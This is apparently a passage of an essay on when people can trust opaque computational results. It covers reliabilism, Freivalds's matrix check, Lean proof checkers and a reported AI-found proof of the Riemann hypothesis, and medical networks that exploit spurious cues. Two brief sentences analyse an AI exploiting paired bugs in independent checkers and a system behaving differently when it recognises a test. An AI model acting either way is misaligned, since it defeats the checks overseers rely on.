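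### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), define a process as opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps that would justify its result. They accept that many simulations are opaque in this sense but argue that scientists can still be justified in trusting them. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People trust their eyesight on roughly this basis, without knowing how the brain processes images.

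Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Scientists can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and fits known data, and whether different models give the same result. They can also look at how well similar simulations have worked in the past and draw on the judgement of experts.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if it was generated by a reliable system, one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. The evidence for reliability now comes from three types of "reliability indicators": the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practices around it, and how a research community comes to regard it as reliable.

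One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data in 2020 and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Someone who wants transparency would look at the system's map of relationships between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells. A reliabilist would ask how people built, tested and maintained the system.

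A good test score isn't enough to justify trusting a result. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on the same measure Gichoya and colleagues used for their X-ray networks. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán still considers the network unreliable. Developers can raise a score by choosing the data and settings carefully, and Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well even though it put the Earth at the centre.

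Durán uses this case to contrast the two approaches, suggesting that transparency might justify believing the network's verdict on a suspect. This seems to underrate transparency. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noted that the study's photos of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources, and that the non-criminals appeared to be smiling slightly. Anyone who looked inside the network and found it was measuring smiles would have had a good reason to reject its verdict.

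### Which record counts

"Most of the time" is too weak a standard for many decisions. A network that is right 60% of the time meets it, but no doctor should rely on that network to rule out cancer. Durán could set the required reliability according to the stakes, which would bring his view closer to the cost model.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a more general objection to Goldman's theory in 1998. Every process, they argued, belongs to many types, and some types are more reliable than others. Suppose a network diagnoses 10,000 patients and gets 95% of them right. It is right about 99% of the 9,000 patients X-rayed on fixed machines, but only 59% of the 1,000 X-rayed on portable ones. For a patient X-rayed on a portable machine, the 95% figure is far too high. A hospital that has noticed the difference can use the 59% figure instead. But there could be many other ways to divide the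 patients, and without some idea of how the network works, the hospital may not know which ones matter.

Social indicators can fail in a different way, because a research community can be wrong about a method for decades while new members learn to trust it from people who already do. A record of success helps only if somebody can independently check whether the results were right, which is easy for weather forecasts and hard for predictions of the climate in 2100.

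Computational reliabilism plausibly explains why scientists trust many opaque tools, but the hard part is deciding how reliable a tool is for a particular case. Doctors did not have to decide this about BenevolentAI before using baricitinib, because the drug could be tested on patients directly. In the British RECOVERY trial, which gave baricitinib to more than 4,000 hospital patients with COVID-19, 12% died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received only usual care.

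### Discovery and the link to the world

Philosophers of science traditionally distinguish how people arrive at a hypothesis from how they justify it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede uses this distinction to argue that a network's opacity doesn't weaken the justification if the network only suggests a hypothesis, which scientists then test in the usual way. The opacity matters when scientists treat the network's output itself as the evidence.

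One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. In 2021 researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from a list of geometric measurements. They found which measurements affected the prediction most, and mathematicians used these to guess a formula. The first guess was false, but they corrected it and proved a theorem, whose proof readers can follow without having to trust the network.

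This works only if an independent test exists and is practical to run. A network that suggests one drug can save years of work even if the drug still has to be tested, but a network that reads 500 X-rays a day is useful because radiologists don't repeat each diagnosis. Most of the networks that worry regulators are like the X-ray reader.

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that scientists' understanding is usually limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is used to study, and not by the model's opacity. Dermatologists know that the appearance of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photos of moles has a well-supported link to the disease. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces lacks a well-supported link, however accurate it is, and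 so does Wu and Zhang's network.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding. Scientists could learn from a network that the appearance of moles predicts cancer, but they would need to know what the network had detected to explain why a certain mole is dangerous. Their objection seems right, though it concerns understanding more than trust. The problem for trust is that evidence of a general link between appearance and cancer doesn't show that a given network uses it. The mole network might be responding to the rulers that doctors often place beside suspicious moles.

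### A quick check of a long multiplication

All of these approaches are ways to look for reasons to trust a process. Sometimes people can instead check the output directly, with much less work than it took to produce, and then the reliability of the process hardly matters.

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a good example in 1977. Suppose a computer multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and returns a matrix C. C has 100 million entries, and the usual method takes 10,000 multiplications for each one, so redoing the whole calculation takes a trillion multiplications.

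To run Freivalds's test, we make a column r of 10,000 zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each. If C is correct, then

A × (B × r) = C × r.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only 10⁸ multiplications. The test does this three times, for a total of 3 × 10⁸, and then compares the two sides.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the coin tosses give r = (0, 1), then B × r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C × r is (22, 51), so the check detects the error. If the tosses give r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the check misses it.

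The test misses a wrong product at most half the time. If C has only one wrong entry, the error shows whenever the coin toss for its column gives a 1. Errors in the same row can cancel out, but changing the toss for one of the faulty columns changes their total, so at most one of that toss's two outcomes can hide the errors.

The probability that twenty independent tests all miss a wrong product is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. The tests take 6 × 10⁹ multiplications in total, or six seconds at a billion a second, compared with about 17 minutes to redo the calculation. Recalculating randomly chosen entries of C would be far less effective at finding a single wrong one. Six seconds would be enough to check 600,000 entries, which would give only a 0.6% chance of finding it.

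The test works whatever method the computer used, even guessing, as long as nobody knew the coin tosses when producing C. Someone who runs the test learns nothing about the steps that led to C, so the process is still epistemically opaque to them, but they have almost no reason to care.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The most striking case of such a check concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function is the sum

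ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself makes no sense. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put a strict limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge had also produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but thought it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable.

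The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent checking programs took less than 28 minutes. At ten seconds a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years just to read the code.

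Mathematicians accepted the proof Alpöge announced although nobody had read it, but they doubted a human-written proof that people could read. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove the same hypothesis. A specialist had already been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

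### What the checkers checked

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. One such rule is that Q follows from "if P, then Q" and P. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, confirms that the two Ps are the same statement and then accepts Q, regardless of what P is about.

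The kernel's check doesn't depend on where a proof came from, so an AI model's failed attempts do little harm, as Kleppmann noted about software. People therefore have to trust the kernel, which is far smaller than the model or the proof.

They also have to trust that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that no whole numbers above zero satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, but a similar slip could turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code didn't state the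 paper's main theorem.

This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement fits in a few lines and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Other theorems are harder to state. Xena mentions a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions.

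### When the checker is wrong

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, produced with the help of AI. The "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

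Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. But after the Collatz case, an AI system specialising in security found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can catch errors the first one misses, but because the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, they don't show how often a second checker would save mathematicians from a false theorem. An AI system that searches for loopholes could still look for a pair of bugs, one in each checker, that would let the same false proof through both.

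*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that now comes with Lean, and a formal proof that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that standard set theory is. Bugs in the compiler used to build con-leche could still cause errors, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under a human expert's supervision. That would be a worry if only con-leche had checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Lean's own kernel and several checkers by other people also accepted it.

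Schliesser's regress of monitors is less serious here than in a bureaucracy. A proof checker is much simpler than the proofs it checks, while the inspectors who watch a ruler's officials are as complicated as the officials. A proof about the checker also needs to be done only once to cover every later use. The regress ends with the assumption that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no one can prove this within set theory unless set theory is inconsistent, but mathematicians relied on the assumption long before they had computers.

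### Knowing that it is true

Certification settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true but did little to explain to mathematicians why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. First was a proof about the Euler equations for fluids, which people could read, followed by a proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations, which still needed proper writing up, and then the Riemann hypothesis.

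Even Alpöge understood only some of the proof. He had guided the early stages, but admits he has little mastery of one of the main areas of mathematics involved. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he paraphrases its summary of how they found the proof and warns that his paraphrase "might make zero sense".

Schliesser discussed this sort of gap in March 2026, in response to an interview with Terence Tao. Tao thinks mathematicians learn a great deal from the journey to a proof, including its dead ends, whereas an AI system skips the journey, as if arriving by helicopter. Schliesser describes this as a trade-off between truth and informativeness. People who find a proof themselves also learn which tools work and how different areas of mathematics are connected. People who receive only the answer may learn a new truth without getting better at finding others.

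Schliesser also argues that such answers are fragile, because somebody very skilled has to check them. Tao had complained in the same interview that AI tools tend to report complete certainty whether or not they are right. The Riemann case suggests that this part of the argument doesn't apply to formal proofs. The certificate didn't depend on how confident Claude was, and nobody had to understand the proof to check it. Skilled people were still needed, but mostly to write the statement and build the checkers, which they had done in advance.

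The loss of informativeness is a better objection. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish proof in the logical sense, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can understand and use elsewhere. In the past the two usually went together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without understanding its main ideas. They argue that a problem is solved only when mathematicians have both. Many mathematicians evidently want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne, a number theorist, explain the proof.

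The proof's opacity looks pragmatic so far, because every step is written down and the work needed to follow the steps has been falling quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a compact version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take a little over five weeks of full-time work, though it may be harder to follow line by line than the readable version, which has 300,000 lines. Lean's kernel and five other checkers accepted the compact version, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

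Rubinstein has also used three AI systems to write a guide to the argument in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November it had 265 pages and had reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims. It proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those. How Claude found the proof is a separate matter. Neither the guide nor the shorter code makes that process any less opaque, but nobody needs to understand it to be sure of the theorem.

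### Claims that no checker can take

A proof checker needs an exact statement, such as "all the other zeros of ζ have a real part of 1/2". The claim "this model will behave well in new situations" is too vague to check until someone defines good behaviour and describes every situation the model might encounter. A mistake in either could be as serious as the zero in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem. Engineers who verify software have the same difficulty, though it is usually easier to specify what a compiler should do than what counts as a good answer to a patient's question.

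People can prove narrower claims about a network, such as that tiny changes to an image never alter its answer. They can also use Freivalds's test to check that a chip has multiplied the network's matrices correctly, but neither method shows that the answer is true.

For everything else, people have to rely on records of past performance, which cover only conditions like those in the tests. Suppose a hospital tries a network on 10,000 randomly chosen patients and finds no serious errors. It can be 95% confident that the network makes serious errors for fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such patients. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and uses it for 5% of patients, the record doesn't cover them. In the worst case, the network is wrong about all of them, and the overall error rate is slightly above 5%. The record is even less useful if a system can recognise a test and behave differently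 during it, as Rousseau's officials might when an inspector arrives.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. It scored 0.93 on new patients from those systems but only 0.82 on patients from a third. About a third of the images from one of the original systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so sorting the images by hospital system alone would have scored 0.86.

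Zech and colleagues then trained a second network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was almost always right. A map of the image areas that most influenced it highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The test at the third hospital had shown that the pneumonia network had a problem, and this partial look inside the second network suggested a likely cause. A hospital that knows the cause can cover the token, or retest the pneumonia network wherever technicians use a different one, without following the rest of the network's steps.
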